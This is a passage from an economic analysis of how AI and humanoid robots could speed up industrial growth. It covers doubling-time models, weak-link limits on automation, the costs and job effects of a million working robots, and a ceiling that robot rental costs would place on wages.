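Even if robots could do every job tomorrow, industry would not start out doubling every year. Today's economy mostly serves consumers and makes too few machines and too little metal to grow that fast. Robots will also probably take over some jobs years before others, and the work left to people could hold back everything else.

### When AI directs human workers

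AI may increase physical output before capable robots exist, by directing human workers. Forethought expects this stage to come first because it needs no progress in robotics. Workers would wear cameras and microphones so that an AI could watch and advise each of them as they worked. The AI could also redesign a factory's procedures and coordinate thousands of people on one project.

Forethought estimates that this could raise physical output about tenfold, by multiplying three gains:

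| Change | Gain | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| More productive workers | 2 times | The best workers in a firm produce 1.5–2 times the average, and American labourers earn $13–26 an hour |
| Better-run firms | 3 times | Top firms are about three times as productive as the average |
| More manual workers | 2 times | A guess about how many people would leave office work |

Multiplying these gains gives 12, which Forethought rounds to 10. That is probably too high. The first two gains overlap, since a top firm does well partly because it employs good workers. The threefold gain is also hard to reconcile with the plant data in the previous section, where the top tenth of American plants get only about 50% more output than the average from the same inputs. Using 1.5 instead of 3 reduces the product to 6.

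Equipment is a bigger problem. A steel mill can't pour ten times as much steel just because its crew works better. In Binder's tables, running plants day and night, with realistic stoppages for maintenance, raises the growth rate by only about 40%, so existing plants could not come close to a tenfold increase in output. That increase would require many more furnaces, machine tools and power stations. The tenfold figure is better read as a guess at how much more work people could do if they had all the equipment they could use.

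Workers might also refuse to wear the sensors, and Forethought acknowledges that regulation and people's ability to adapt will affect how quickly firms start using the sensors. Still, even a twofold gain in the factories that make machinery would help, because an automated economy would be short of machinery from the start.

### Why growth would start slowly

Construction and machinery make up a far smaller share of American output than they would in the mix of industries that would grow fastest. A country that suddenly had capable robots would have plenty of restaurants, shops and clinics but few factories able to build more factories.

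Binder uses a simple model to estimate how long the change would take. Suppose a country produces Y a year, and investors put a share s of that into a new, fully automated sector. The sector reinvests everything it earns, so its capital K grows as

dK/dt = gK + sY

where g is the von Neumann growth rate. If the sector starts with nothing, its capital after t years is

K = (sY / g) × (e^(gt) − 1)

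The country's output has doubled once the automated sector produces as much as the old economy. To do that, it needs capital worth κY, where κ is the capital-output ratio, the value of equipment and buildings needed for each dollar of yearly output. Setting K equal to κY gives the time to the first doubling:

T = (1/g) × ln(1 + gκ/s)

The table uses g = 0.6 and κ = 3, which are close to American values.

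| Share of output invested (s) | Output doubles after | Output quadruples after |
|---|---|---|
| 13% | 4.5 years | 6.3 years |
| 1% | 8.7 years | 10.5 years |
| 0.1% | 12.5 years | 14.3 years |

The top row is roughly the most the United States could invest without greatly changing what it makes. Gross private investment is about 18% of its output, and about 13% of output goes into physical capital such as buildings, equipment and housing. The bottom row is about $30 billion a year, which a single large company could afford.

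Cutting the investment 130-fold delays the first doubling by only eight years. Outside money matters mainly at the beginning, because the sector's own reinvestment soon becomes much larger. A few determined investors could therefore start an industrial explosion even if most of the economy took no part, provided their machines could do every job.

However, the model treats all capital as interchangeable and assumes that money can buy any amount of it. In reality, a country that spends 13% of its output on capital mostly gets houses, offices and ordinary equipment. Its builders could move to factory sites fairly quickly, but it would have to build new plants to make more machine tools.

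### The transition industry by industry

Binder therefore also models the transition across 71 American industries. An imaginary planner decides how much of each industry's capacity to use and which industries to expand. No industry can produce more than its plants allow. Investment can use only the output that remains after the economy has supplied its own materials, replaced worn-out equipment and kept consumption at today's level.

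Over a long enough period, the best plan is to shift first towards the fastest-growing mix of industries and switch to the desired product near the end, almost regardless of which product the planner wants. Economists call this the turnpike theorem, because a driver on a long trip will go out of the way to reach a fast road.

Machinery and metal output double within months because they start small compared with what rapid growth requires. Energy grows the slowest of the important industries because it is already a large part of the economy, which leaves less room to divert resources to it, and because power stations need a lot of capital. Binder uses the output of utilities, which mostly supply electricity, as the best single measure of the economy's size.

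| Hours that plants run | Share of output saved | Delay before new capital works | Utility output doubles after | Quadruples after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As now | All but today's consumption | None | 4.3 years | 6.2 years |
| Day and night | All but today's consumption | None | 2.4 years | 3.8 years |
| Day and night | 50% | None | 2.6 years | 4.5 years |
| Day and night | 50% | 6 months | 4.3 years | 6.6 years |
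| Day and night | 50% | 1 year | 5.8 years | 8.4 years |
| Day and night | 30% | 6 months | 5.3 years | 8.5 years |
| Day and night | 30% | 1 year | 6.7 years | Over 10 years |

Binder thinks the first doubling would most plausibly take four to five years. In the central case, with half of output saved and a six-month delay, the second doubling takes 2.3 years, about half as long as the first. By then the economy has nearly reached its fastest-growing mix.

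Saving more than about 70% of output brings no further gain, because the machinery industries can't expand any faster. Dismantling existing buildings and equipment doesn't help much either. The United States has roughly $50 trillion of them, but most either serve people's current needs or are housing, which is of little use in a factory. Even recovering an unrealistically large share of their value would save only a few months.

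The number of robots grows from almost nothing to more than 20 million in about four years, and to hundreds of millions by the eighth year. The four-year figure is near the upper end of what the production estimates for humanoids allow. In Binder's model, the supply of robots doesn't limit growth because robots are cheap compared with the power stations and factories they work in.

Four to five years is a fairly optimistic estimate for an economy like today's. It assumes that plants run day and night from the start. At current hours, the first doubling takes 4.3 years without delays and probably more than six with them. The estimate also assumes that the planner makes no mistakes and keeps using today's fuels, although clean power would slow growth considerably. The economic model in *GATE* (2025) includes a cost that Binder leaves out, which firms incur when they expand their capital quickly.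 A machine-tool maker that tries to triple in size in a year has to train new staff, pay for rushed deliveries and scrap a lot of bad parts.

However, the economy may begin to change before full automation arrives, as companies build data centres and robot plants. China also has less to rearrange than the United States, because it makes more than half of the world's steel and invests about 40% of its output.

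### Weak links

Everything so far assumes that machines can do all the work. Many economists doubt this, mainly because of weak links, which are tasks that nobody can automate or speed up and that limit the output of everything that depends on them. *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) develops this argument in detail.

They treat production as a long list of tasks, all of them necessary. If Y₁, Y₂ and so on are the amounts of each task that get done, total output is

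Y = (Y₁^((σ−1)/σ) + Y₂^((σ−1)/σ) + …)^(σ/(σ−1))

Here σ is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. When σ is 0, tasks can't replace one another, just as a carmaker with too few engines gains nothing from extra tyres. When σ is below 1, total output stays finite even if most tasks are done in infinite amounts. The March 2026 version of the paper sets σ at 0.3, and a later one lowers it to 0.2, according to Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), a blog post that criticises the argument.

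The best evidence that σ is low comes from computers. Their share of American business income fell from about 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0% today, even though a chip now has 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s. Firms use far more computing than before, but its price has fallen so much that they spend a smaller share of their income on it. If computing could easily replace other inputs, its share of national income should have risen as it became cheaper.

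The same logic gives low estimates of what AI could add. If machines performed some tasks without limit and nothing else changed, output would rise by a factor of

(1 / (1 − a))^(σ/(1−σ))

where a is those tasks' share of all costs. With a at 50% and σ at 0.2, output rises by 19%. This matches the result for automating all mental work in an article by Jones that Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) summarises. By the same formula, unlimited free software, at 2% of the economy, would add only about 0.5%.

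To measure how quickly machines have taken over tasks, Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT to list the essential tasks in each industry and judge how far firms had automated each one in different years. By this measure, the automated share of tasks across American business rose from 33% in 1950 to 81% in 2023. Each year, firms automated about 1.7% of the tasks that people still did.

Jones and Tonetti combined these figures with official productivity data and found that machines improve at their tasks at least three percentage points a year faster than people do. Automation helps mostly by moving tasks from slowly improving people to quickly improving machines. If firms had automated no new tasks after 1950, at least 87% of the later productivity growth would not have happened, even if machines had kept improving at the tasks they already did.

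In a simulation of the future, new ideas improve the machines, which take over more tasks, including research tasks, and so produce more ideas. If AI continues the historical pattern, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13% higher than on the present trend.

In a faster scenario, machines throughout the economy improve as quickly as they have in the computer industry. The May talk slides for *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) show growth reaching 7.3% in 2030 and 13% in 2040, up from about 6% and 10% in the March paper. In the March version, income becomes infinite before 2060 unless people must always do some tasks. The scenario's dates are illustrations, not forecasts, because its growth starts at more than 4% a year, twice the actual rate.

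### How far to trust the slow scenario

The idea of weak links is well supported, but the slow forecast depends heavily on a few inputs. One is the rate at which firms automate human tasks. The March paper gives an approximate measure of the feedback between ideas and automation:

Φ ≈ (0.5% + 1.43x) / 3%

where x is the yearly automation rate. Growth explodes if Φ is above 1. The historical rate of 1.7% gives 0.98 and the computer industry's 4% gives 2.1, so the dividing line is at about 1.75%. American business is almost exactly on it, and nobody should trust ChatGPT's estimates to a twentieth of a percentage point. Jones and Tonetti themselves call the measurement "heroic". When they halved the automation rate as a check, the minimum gap between the improvement of machines and people fell from 3.6 percentage points to 0.1.

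The simulations also keep investment at 20% of output forever. With $2.50 of capital for each dollar of yearly output, that adds 8% to the capital stock each year, while 5% wears out. Even a fully automated economy would then grow by only 3% a year, apart from any improvement in its machines. If it invested 80% of its output, it would grow by 27%. Binder's planner invests more than 60% by the second year and nearly 90% by the fourth. The simulations therefore mostly leave out robots building more robots, although an economy that could manufacture its own workers would have good reason to invest far more than 20%.

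The two sides also measure different things. Jones and Tonetti are interested in national income, which includes services such as haircuts and nursing. Their examples of work that people may still be doing in decades are caring for a confused patient through the night, rewiring a renovated building, teaching kindergarten, negotiating a delicate deal and playing professional sport. Of these, only rewiring is clearly needed to build a steel mill. Slow automation of the others would restrain national income, because services that still need people become expensive compared with manufactured goods, but the output of steel, power and robots could still double every year or two.

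Industry has weak links of its own, though, such as repairing unusual machines and scraping the surfaces of machine tools. Those jobs would limit physical output as well if people had to keep doing them.

### How much human work is too much

Suppose people start out doing every task, and machines then take over some tasks and can do unlimited amounts of them. Suppose also that doing more of one task can't make up for doing less of another. If workers can't change jobs, output doesn't rise, because the remaining tasks have the same number of people as before. If workers can move and 5% of tasks are still human, each of those tasks can have 20 times as many workers, so output can rise 20-fold. If 50% are still human, output can only double.

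The gains are larger if tasks can partly replace one another. Output rises by a factor of (1/h)^(σ/(1−σ)) if workers stay put, and by (1/h)^(1/(1−σ)) if they move.

| Tasks that stay human | σ | Workers stay put | Workers move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | No gain | 2 times |
| 50% | 0.2 | 1.2 times | 2.4 times |
| 50% | 0.3 | 1.3 times | 2.7 times |
| 5% | 0 | No gain | 20 times |
| 5% | 0.2 | 2.1 times | 42 times |
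| 5% | 0.3 | 3.6 times | 72 times |

Whether workers can move to other tasks matters far more than the exact value of σ. The estimates of small gains from free software and automated mental work assume that workers don't move, as does Jones and Tonetti's figure for automating 95% of tasks, but their simulations of the future let workers move.

Binder uses the 20-fold case to argue that the limit would take effect late. Output has to double 4.3 times to grow 20-fold. If the first doubling takes 4.3 years, the second 2.3 years and each later one about 14 months, that growth would take between nine and ten years. Binder expects the much larger machine economy to have found ways to automate the last tasks by then.

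That is a reasonable answer if only 5% of the work stays human. If half does, output stops growing after one doubling, just before fast growth would begin. Robots do such narrow jobs today that the first useful factory robots will probably leave people with much more than 5% of the work. Moving everyone to the remaining tasks would also take time. An accountant can't become a machine-tool fitter in a few months, although an AI in a headset might help apprentice fitters learn faster than they do now.

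If more of one task can't make up for less of another, output per worker can grow only as fast as the list of human tasks shrinks. At the historical rate of 1.7% a year, the list halves about every 41 years. Once the remaining human tasks limit output, engineers would have to automate half of them every year to keep output doubling annually.

AI could plausibly break with the historical rate because one system can learn many tasks, whereas engineers used to design a separate machine for each. Bayesian Investor argues that the data behind the slow forecast, which end between 2017 and 2023, are too old to show this change. The post predicts that growth will reach at least 30% a year by 2040, and that robots will do general work as well as a typical person around the end of this decade. So far, the evidence supports the change in method more than the predicted dates. Robot makers now train general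 models, but their machines still need new training for most factory jobs. Jones points out that self-driving cars are still spreading more than 20 years after the American military's 2005 race for driverless vehicles.

### Adoption, permits and demand

Firms were slow to adopt earlier technologies. Rinehart (2026) told the US Senate that Thomas Edison was experimenting with electric light in the 1870s, but American factories did not finish switching to electric power until the 1940s. To get the full benefit, owners had to rebuild factories laid out around a central steam engine, and many waited until the old building wore out.

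Binder expects AI workers to spread more like newly arrived skilled labourers than like trains or cars, because an employer could give them existing jobs. Businesses and households have also adopted generative AI faster than they did the personal computer or the internet. Binder calls a few years of slow adoption "a rounding error" next to the uncertainty about when such AI will arrive.

A delay as long as electrification's would be much longer than that. But growth could begin without most firms adopting robots, because new companies could build automated plants from scratch while old ones carried on as before. In the simple model, very slow adoption corresponds to investing 0.1% of output instead of 13%, which delays the first doubling by eight years rather than decades.

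Developers would still need permission to build, and slow approvals are a bigger problem when growth is fast. If a power station needs five years of permits and the economy doubles every year, developers have to apply now for enough plants to raise capacity to 32 times its present level. A planning office would find such an application absurd, and local residents would object to it. Regulators could avoid the problem by approving standard designs or whole industrial zones in advance, but they would have to do so before the need was obvious.

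Binder doubts that regulation could stop the process everywhere. If one American state banned the robots, companies would build in another, and a country that refused them would fall behind countries that accepted them. An agreement between the United States and China would also have to cover every other country that could import robots and AI. These are good reasons to think a worldwide ban would be hard to maintain, but weaker reasons to think governments couldn't delay the process. Only places with enough land, power, ports and industrial suppliers could start quickly, and the governments of a few large countries control most of those places.

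Demand should not run out early. Raising everyone in the world to the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output, or over three doublings. Governments might also buy machines and weapons on a large scale. But investors would build more steel mills only if they expected customers to be able to pay for the steel, and that depends on who earns an income once machines do the work.

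For the first few years, investors would compete with everyone else for machinery, metal and builders, so Binder expects the prices of physical goods to rise and idle factories to reopen. More people might work in factories during the boom than before it.

### When full automation might arrive

Forecasts of when full automation will arrive differ by decades. Bayesian Investor expects AI to exceed human productivity by about 2030 at whatever tasks growth requires. In Jones and Tonetti's fast scenario, the last human tasks disappear shortly before 2060, if they disappear at all. In their slow scenario, this happens well into the next century. Binder says nobody knows whether AI that can do all human mental work will arrive in 2030 or 2050.

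These dates refer to different extents of automation. A forecast about the tasks needed for industrial growth can come true while nurses and teachers still have jobs, but full automation in Jones and Tonetti's sense covers the whole economy. The narrower forecast is the relevant one for a self-replicating industrial base, and it should come true first.

Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) found in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* that experts disagree about those effects mainly because they differ on what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and less because they differ on when it will arrive. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, likewise traces most of the gap between economists and AI researchers to weak links.

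In Binder's central case, if industry were fully automated in 2040, energy output would double by about 2044 and again by about 2047. If full automation came in 2030 instead, both doublings would happen ten years earlier. If people still had to do half of the work, the second doubling would not happen until machines could take over more of that work.

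## What a million working humanoid robots would change

Companies could have a million humanoids at work well before machines can do every job in industry. If output doubles at least once a year, the total built will pass a million between 2028 and 2030. Many of those robots, however, will entertain visitors or collect training data instead of doing useful work. The effect of a million working robots depends heavily on how much work each one does.

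### How much work they could do

The table shows three levels of performance. At the low level, a robot works less than half the time and takes more than three times as long as a person to do a task, which is near the better end of what Rivière and Denain found for today's robots. The middle level is the half-speed robot from the earlier cost example. The high level is continuous work at human speed, as in Binder's six-week payback. No real robot could quite reach the high level, because every machine has to stop for repairs.

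| Level | Uptime | Speed against a person | Hours of human work a year | Full-time equivalents | Value at $30 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 40% | 30% | 1.05 billion | 0.53 million | $32 billion |
| Middle | 80% | 50% | 3.5 billion | 1.75 million | $105 billion |
| High | 100% | 100% | 8.76 billion | 4.38 million | $263 billion |

American production workers in manufacturing earned an average of $30.43 an hour in October 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. Employers also pay for insurance and payroll taxes, so each hour of work costs them somewhat more.

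The next table compares the robots' work with that of several groups of people. The American employment figures are for October 2026, and the vacancy figures, from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Job Openings and Labor Turnover* (2026), are for July. China's economic census counted about 105 million people in manufacturing companies in 2018. China's National Bureau of Statistics put the population aged 16 to 59 at 858 million at the end of 2024, 6.8 million fewer than a year earlier.

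| Group | People | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US manufacturing employees | 12.7 million | 4% | 14% | 35% |
| US factory production workers | 8.8 million | 6% | 20% | 50% |
| Unfilled US factory jobs | 580,000 | 91% | 3 times | 8 times |
| Manufacturing workers in China | 105 million | 0.5% | 2% | 4% |
| Yearly fall in China's working-age population | 6.8 million | 8% | 26% | 64% |

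A million robots would therefore be a big addition to American manufacturing and a small one to Chinese manufacturing. At the middle level, they would offset about three months of the fall in China's working-age population. Offsetting the whole fall would take 3.9 million new robots every year, but companies will probably ship only about 54,000 worldwide in 2026. China could need fewer, because not everyone aged 16 to 59 has a job and it can also raise its retirement age or move more people out of farming.

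The match between low-level robots and American vacancies is less meaningful than it looks. Manufacturers hired 288,000 people in July and lost 286,000, so the 580,000 openings equal about two months of hiring at July's rate. Some are for electricians and engineers, whose jobs a slow robot could not do. Factory employment is growing only slightly, with a gain of 13,000 jobs in November (Smith, 2026, *November Jobs Report*).

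### What they would cost to run

At $30,000 each, a million robots would cost $30 billion. That is slightly more than the $25 billion Tesla planned to invest in 2026, according to The Next Web's *The factory that built your iPhone is now building the robot* (2026). If each robot draws 1 kilowatt, a million working at once would need 1 gigawatt, about the output of a large nuclear reactor.

The robots would also need about 33,000 servers, on Binder's central assumption that one server can run 30 robots. These servers would cost $14 billion, including their share of the data centres, and draw another 0.4 gigawatts. If each robot needed 100 times as much computing, which is within the range of plausible estimates, the servers would cost $1.4 trillion and draw 40 gigawatts. The computing would then cost more than the work was worth, even at the high level.

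The yearly account below uses the central assumption, which prices computing at $2.50 an hour for each AI processor, or $0.67 for each hour a robot works. The other assumptions match the earlier cost example, except that power use is twice as high and the number of robots per supervisor rises with performance, from 5 to 10 to 50.

| Billions of dollars a year | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
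| Robots, replaced every three years | 10.0 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| Maintenance | 6.0 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| Computing | 2.3 | 4.7 | 5.8 |
| Power | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| Supervision | 21.0 | 21.0 | 5.3 |
| Total cost | 39.7 | 42.4 | 28.0 |
| Value of the work | 31.5 | 105.1 | 262.8 |
| Value minus cost | −8.2 | 62.7 | 234.8 |

At the low level, the robots lose money. They also need about 350,000 full-time supervisors to do the work of 530,000 people, so they free only about 180,000 workers. At the middle level, they need the same number of supervisors but do over three times as much work, at a cost of about $12 an hour.

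The result depends heavily on wages. In a country where workers cost $8 an hour, supervisors would presumably cost $8 too, and middle-level robots would cost $7.70 for each hour of human work they replaced, so their owners would barely break even.

The $6 billion maintenance budget has to cover technicians and parts. If a middle-level robot breaks down once every 1,000 working hours and each repair takes five hours, a million robots would need about 17,500 full-time technicians, who would cost around $1 billion at $30 an hour. If the robots broke down every 100 hours, they would need 175,000 technicians, whose pay alone would exceed the budget.

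Spare parts could strain suppliers even more than budgets. If owners replaced the 12 strain-wave reducers in each robot after 10,000 hours, about the life that one leading maker advertises, a million middle-level robots would need 8.4 million new reducers a year, or 70% of estimated world output. If the robots last three years, factories would also have to build 333,000 a year to keep the number at a million, about six times the likely output in 2026.

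### Where they would go first

Denain and Rivière expect logistics, warehousing and light manufacturing to drive early demand, because these jobs don't require fully dexterous hands. American warehouses employ 1.84 million people, and a million middle-level robots could do almost as much work as all of them. Electronics assembly is another early target. The Next Web reports that UBTech and Foxconn, the main assembler of iPhones, agreed in 2025 to put UBTech's humanoids on iPhone lines. The agreement isn't evidence of how much of the assembly the robots can do.

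Within a factory, night and weekend shifts are a natural place to start, because the building and machines are already there and few people want the hours. A robot's slowness also matters less when it tends a machine that takes much longer than the robot does. If a machine tool needs 20 minutes to cut a part, a robot that takes two minutes to load it instead of one reduces the tool's output by less than 5%. A robot that took twice as long as a person would halve the output of a line where people do all the work by hand.

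The effect on total output depends on whether factories have spare machine time. Suppose all million robots worked at the middle level in American factories alongside the existing staff. If the machines were already busy, the extra labour would add roughly its own value of $105 billion, about 4% of the $2.6 trillion of value that American manufacturers added in 2022. If the factories had idle machines, enough materials and willing customers, output could rise nearly in line with labour, by up to 14%. The gain would probably be closer to 4% at first, since manufacturers could already hire night crews if the extra sales justified the wages.

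Robots would also weaken one reason for putting factories in low-wage countries. A product that takes ten hours of labour costs $220 more to make where people earn $30 an hour than where they earn $8. With middle-level robots in both places, the gap would shrink to about $44, all of it from supervisors' wages, and with high-level robots it would shrink to about $4. Companies would then care more about power, transport, tariffs and how close their suppliers are.

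That last consideration favours Asia for now. Several Chinese makers of phone parts are moving into humanoids, according to The Next Web, and one of them, Lingyi iTech, aims to make 500,000 robots a year by 2030. Foxconn planned to start making humanoids in Vietnam in November 2026. An American factory that replaced its assembly workers with robots might still have to import the robots and most of the parts they assemble. Robots could therefore bring assembly back to rich countries without bringing back many jobs or much of the supply chain.

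### What industrial robots did to jobs and wages

The best-known evidence on earlier robots comes from *Robots and Jobs* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2020), which studied 722 local labour markets in the United States between 1990 and 2007. The paper estimated each area's exposure to robots from the industries it already had and from how fast European factories in those industries adopted robots. Simply comparing places with more and fewer robots could mislead, because those places may differ in many other ways.

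"Robots and Jobs: Evidence from US Labor Markets" found that one more robot per thousand workers lowered the share of the population in work by 0.2 percentage points and wages by 0.42%. Each robot eliminated about 3.3 jobs, for a total of roughly 400,000 from 1990 to 2007. These national figures depend partly on a model of trade between areas, because an area without robots can still benefit when another area's products become cheaper.

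If all million humanoids went to the United States, they would add about six robots per thousand workers. A straight-line projection from the study gives 3.3 million fewer jobs and wages 2.6% lower. But the increase in robots would be about six times the one in the study, and a middle-level humanoid probably does less work than a welding arm in a car plant, so the projection is useful mainly as an indication of scale.

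Studies elsewhere disagree about total employment:

- In 17 rich countries, Graetz and Michaels (2018), in *Robots at Work*, found that robots raised yearly productivity growth by about 0.36 percentage points without clearly reducing total employment. The share of work done by less skilled people fell.
- In Germany, Dauth, Findeisen and colleagues (2021), in *The Adjustment of Labor Markets to Robots*, found that new service jobs made up for lost manufacturing jobs. Most existing factory workers stayed with their employer, often in a different role, while fewer young people entered manufacturing.
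- In Japan, Adachi, Kawaguchi and Saito (2024), in *Robots and Employment*, found that cheaper robots increased employment as well as robot use.
- In China, Giuntella, Lu and Wang (2025), in *How do Workers Adjust to Robots?*, found large losses. Where exposure to robots was one standard deviation higher, employment was 7.5% lower and hourly earnings were 9% lower. People who kept their jobs worked longer hours.

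Some of the disagreement comes from whether researchers study individual companies or whole industries. *Robots and Firms* (Koch, Manuylov and Smolka, 2021) found that Spanish manufacturers that adopted robots increased both output and jobs. But a company that cuts its costs can take customers from rivals that don't. *Competing with Robots* (Acemoglu, Lelarge and Restrepo, 2020) found that French adopters added workers but their competitors lost more, so employment in the industry as a whole fell. When a country has strong exports, some of those losses can fall on foreign competitors, which may help explain the milder results in Germany and Japan.

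The Chinese study is probably the most relevant to humanoids, because China installs most of the world's new industrial robots and makes most humanoids. The people most exposed to robots lost work and pay, even though the working-age population was falling for part of the period when robots were spreading. This contradicts the common assumption that a shrinking workforce protects workers from automation.

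A labour shortage can still matter in a particular industry. *Robots and Labor in Nursing Homes* (Lee, Iizuka and Eggleston, 2025) found that Japanese nursing homes with robots employed more care workers and had less trouble keeping them. These homes struggled to find staff, and the robots helped with tasks such as lifting and monitoring residents while people did the rest. Homes that buy robots may also be better managed, which would explain part of the difference.

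### Why humanoids may have different effects

Most industrial arms went to a few industries, mainly cars and electronics, and each arm did one fixed task. Workers displaced by the arms could look for jobs that the arms could not do. A capable humanoid could work in a warehouse one month and a food plant the next, so it might compete for the jobs displaced workers would otherwise take. The German result depended on growth in services, and humanoids may eventually compete for service jobs too.

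Humanoids could also spread faster than robot arms did. A company that installs an arm often spends more on fixtures, safety fencing and programming than on the arm itself. If a humanoid could take over an existing workstation, the company would avoid most of that expense and could rent robots for a busy season. This would make it easier for small firms to automate, and workers would have less time to adjust than they had with arms.

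The size of the cost saving also matters. When a robot is much cheaper than a person, prices can fall, customers can buy more and companies can hire for the remaining tasks. Acemoglu and Restrepo use the term "so-so technologies" for inventions that save only a little, so that the worker loses a job and hardly anyone gains. A middle-level robot would save about $18 an hour if it replaced a $30-an-hour worker, but only 30 cents if it replaced an $8-an-hour worker. Mediocre humanoids could therefore do the most harm relative to their benefits in low-wage factories, if subsidies or staff turnover led managers to buy them.

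With the first million robots, these effects would be small worldwide but possibly severe in particular places. At the middle level, the robots would do less than 2% of China's manufacturing work, but 50,000 of them in a single industrial city could do the work of nearly 90,000 people. Full automation would raise harder questions about wages, because people might have no other tasks to move to.

### Two uses for the same million

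A million robots could do general factory and warehouse work, or they could make parts, tools and factories for more robots. General work has the advantage that customers already pay for it. At the middle level, it would earn owners about $63 billion a year after costs, enough to buy another 2.1 million robots at $30,000 each. But current reducer output limits production to about 500,000 robots a year, regardless of how much owners can spend.

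Making more robots would take only part of the million's labour. Suppose that wages throughout the supply chain account for 60% of the cost of a $30,000 robot, roughly labour's share of the American economy. At $30 an hour, each robot then takes 600 hours of work from mine to final assembly. A million middle-level robots could supply enough hours to build 5.8 million new robots a year, and about 171,000 of them could do all the work needed to build a million a year.

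Assembly plants would need even fewer robots. By Denain and Rivière's staffing estimates, between 46,000 and 91,000 middle-level robots could build and run enough plants to make ten million humanoids a year, if they were skilled enough. The rest of the million would be more useful at suppliers and on construction sites, where new capacity takes longer to add.

The potential gain is a shorter doubling time. Suppose companies already make robots at a rate of a million a year. If that rate doubles every d years and no robots wear out, the number built after t years, in millions, is

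(d / ln 2) × (2^(t/d) − 1)

The table compares two guesses at the pace, 12 months when people do nearly all the work and 9 months when robots help.

| Doubling time of robot output | Built after three years | Built after five years |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 10 million | 45 million |
| 9 months | 16 million | 109 million |

The faster pace adds 6 million robots in three years and 64 million in five. At the middle level, the 6 million could do the work of more than 10 million people, compared with 1.75 million for the original robots.

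Even if the owners took all million robots away from general work, a fairly small increase in the speed of robot production would make up for the lost labour. Over three years, shortening the doubling time from 12 months to about nine and a half would replace the three million robot-years lost. Over five years, shortening it to eleven and a half months would be enough. This calculation assumes that customers want all the new robots and that materials and power keep up, so it becomes less reliable as the numbers grow.

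However, extra labour speeds up production only where a shortage of labour limits it. Robots that can carry and lift could help to keep construction sites running around the clock, but they could do little about a shortage of grinding machines if hand scraping limits grinder production. More workers would not have increased Leaderdrive's sales in 2025 either, because it already had spare capacity. If robots couldn't relieve the shortages that limit production, diverting all of them would leave the doubling time at 12 months and give up $105 billion of useful work a year.

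The robots might still speed up progress by generating training data, which Denain and Rivière list as one way robots could help to produce better robots. A million robots at the middle level would work about 7 billion hours a year, compared with the hundreds of thousands of hours of data that Tesla had reportedly collected by September 2026. But most recordings would repeat the same few motions. Robots that stack boxes all year would provide little data for training later robots to fit bearings or repair a grinder, so even a few thousand robots in parts factories and repair shops could provide more valuable data than hundreds of thousands in warehouses.

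Companies could move robots into the supply chain without a central plan. If reducers became scarce, their price would rise, and reducer makers could afford to pay more for robots than warehouses could. They would do so only if robots could set up machines, change worn tools and assemble gears. A million robots with those skills could bring the next million much sooner than a million that could only move boxes, which would mostly add to the supply of warehouse labour.

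## Wages, prices and ownership in a largely automated economy

Robots that could both assemble gears and carry boxes would compete with people for most factory jobs. The cost of renting such a robot would then limit what those jobs could pay. That cost should fall as robots take over the work of making robots, although wages could rise for several years first.

### The robot-rental ceiling on wages

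If a robot can do a job as well as a person, the wage for that job can't stay far above the cost of renting the robot. When a person costs more for the same work, employers will rent robots, and the profits will encourage other companies to build more of them. Workers then have to accept lower pay or find another job. The wage can be below the rental cost, because employers then have no reason to switch.

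The owner of a robot has to recover its price, with interest, before it wears out, and also has to cover its running costs. The ceiling on the hourly wage is

w = (a × P + m) / h

where P is the robot's price, m is its yearly running cost and h is its effective hours per year. The factor a is the share of the price that the owner must earn each year. For a robot that lasts n years, at an interest rate of r,

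a = r / (1 − (1 + r)^(−n))

The half-speed robot from the earlier cost example costs $30,000 and lasts three years. At 5% interest, a is 0.367, so recovering its price takes about $11,020 a year. Maintenance adds $6,000, power $350 and computing about $4,700. Under full automation, AI does the supervision. The total is $22,070 for 3,504 effective hours, so the ceiling is $6.30 an hour.

The table varies the price, interest rate and speed. It keeps maintenance at 20% of the robot's price and leaves the cost of power and computing unchanged.

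| Robot price | Interest rate | Speed against a person | Wage ceiling per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| $60,000 | 50% | 0.5 | $17.00 |
| $30,000 | 50% | 0.5 | $9.20 |
| $30,000 | 5% | 0.5 | $6.30 |
| $10,000 | 5% | 0.5 | $3.10 |
| $10,000 | 5% | 1 | $1.50 |

The ceiling applies to everything an employer pays for an hour of work, including payroll taxes and insurance, so workers would take home less than the ceiling. A minimum wage above it would not protect these jobs, because employers would rent robots instead.

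The ceiling takes effect only once companies can build enough robots. While robots are scarce, employers bid for them, and their owners can charge nearly as much as a human worker would cost.

Labour's share of income also depends on whether robots can make robots. Trammell and Korinek describe a model by Dilip Mookherjee and Debraj Ray in which robots can replace people in ordinary production but may be worse at making robots. If each robot assigned to robot-making can, with enough equipment, produce more than one extra robot, robots multiply without human help and labour's share falls to zero. Otherwise, the supply of people to build robots limits the whole economy, and labour receives nearly all income, although wages stop growing.

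### What the main models predict

The oldest of the main models, Hanson's *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence* (2001), assumes that intelligent machines can do any human job and that their price halves every two years. At first these machines are too expensive for most jobs, and wages rise because ordinary computers make workers more productive. Once the machines are cheap enough to replace people, economic growth jumps from 4.3% to 45% a year, while wages fall as fast as machine prices and may drop below what a person needs to live.

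Hanson also noted that owners lose money when newer machines are cheaper. The yearly rent on a machine that never wears out is its price times the sum of the interest rate and the rate at which its price is falling. If interest is 5% and prices fall by 20% a year, the rent is 25% of the price, compared with 5% if prices were steady. Rapid progress therefore lowers both prices and rents but keeps rents high relative to prices.

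*Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) treats wages as the result of a race between automation and investment. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, here means AI that can do every task people can.) Automation leaves people with fewer tasks, which pushes wages down. Investment gives the economy more machines, which makes the remaining human tasks more valuable. The paper simulates four scenarios.

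| Scenario | Progress of automation | What happens to wages |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | Machines take over 1% of the remaining tasks each year | Rise roughly in line with output, at about 2% a year |
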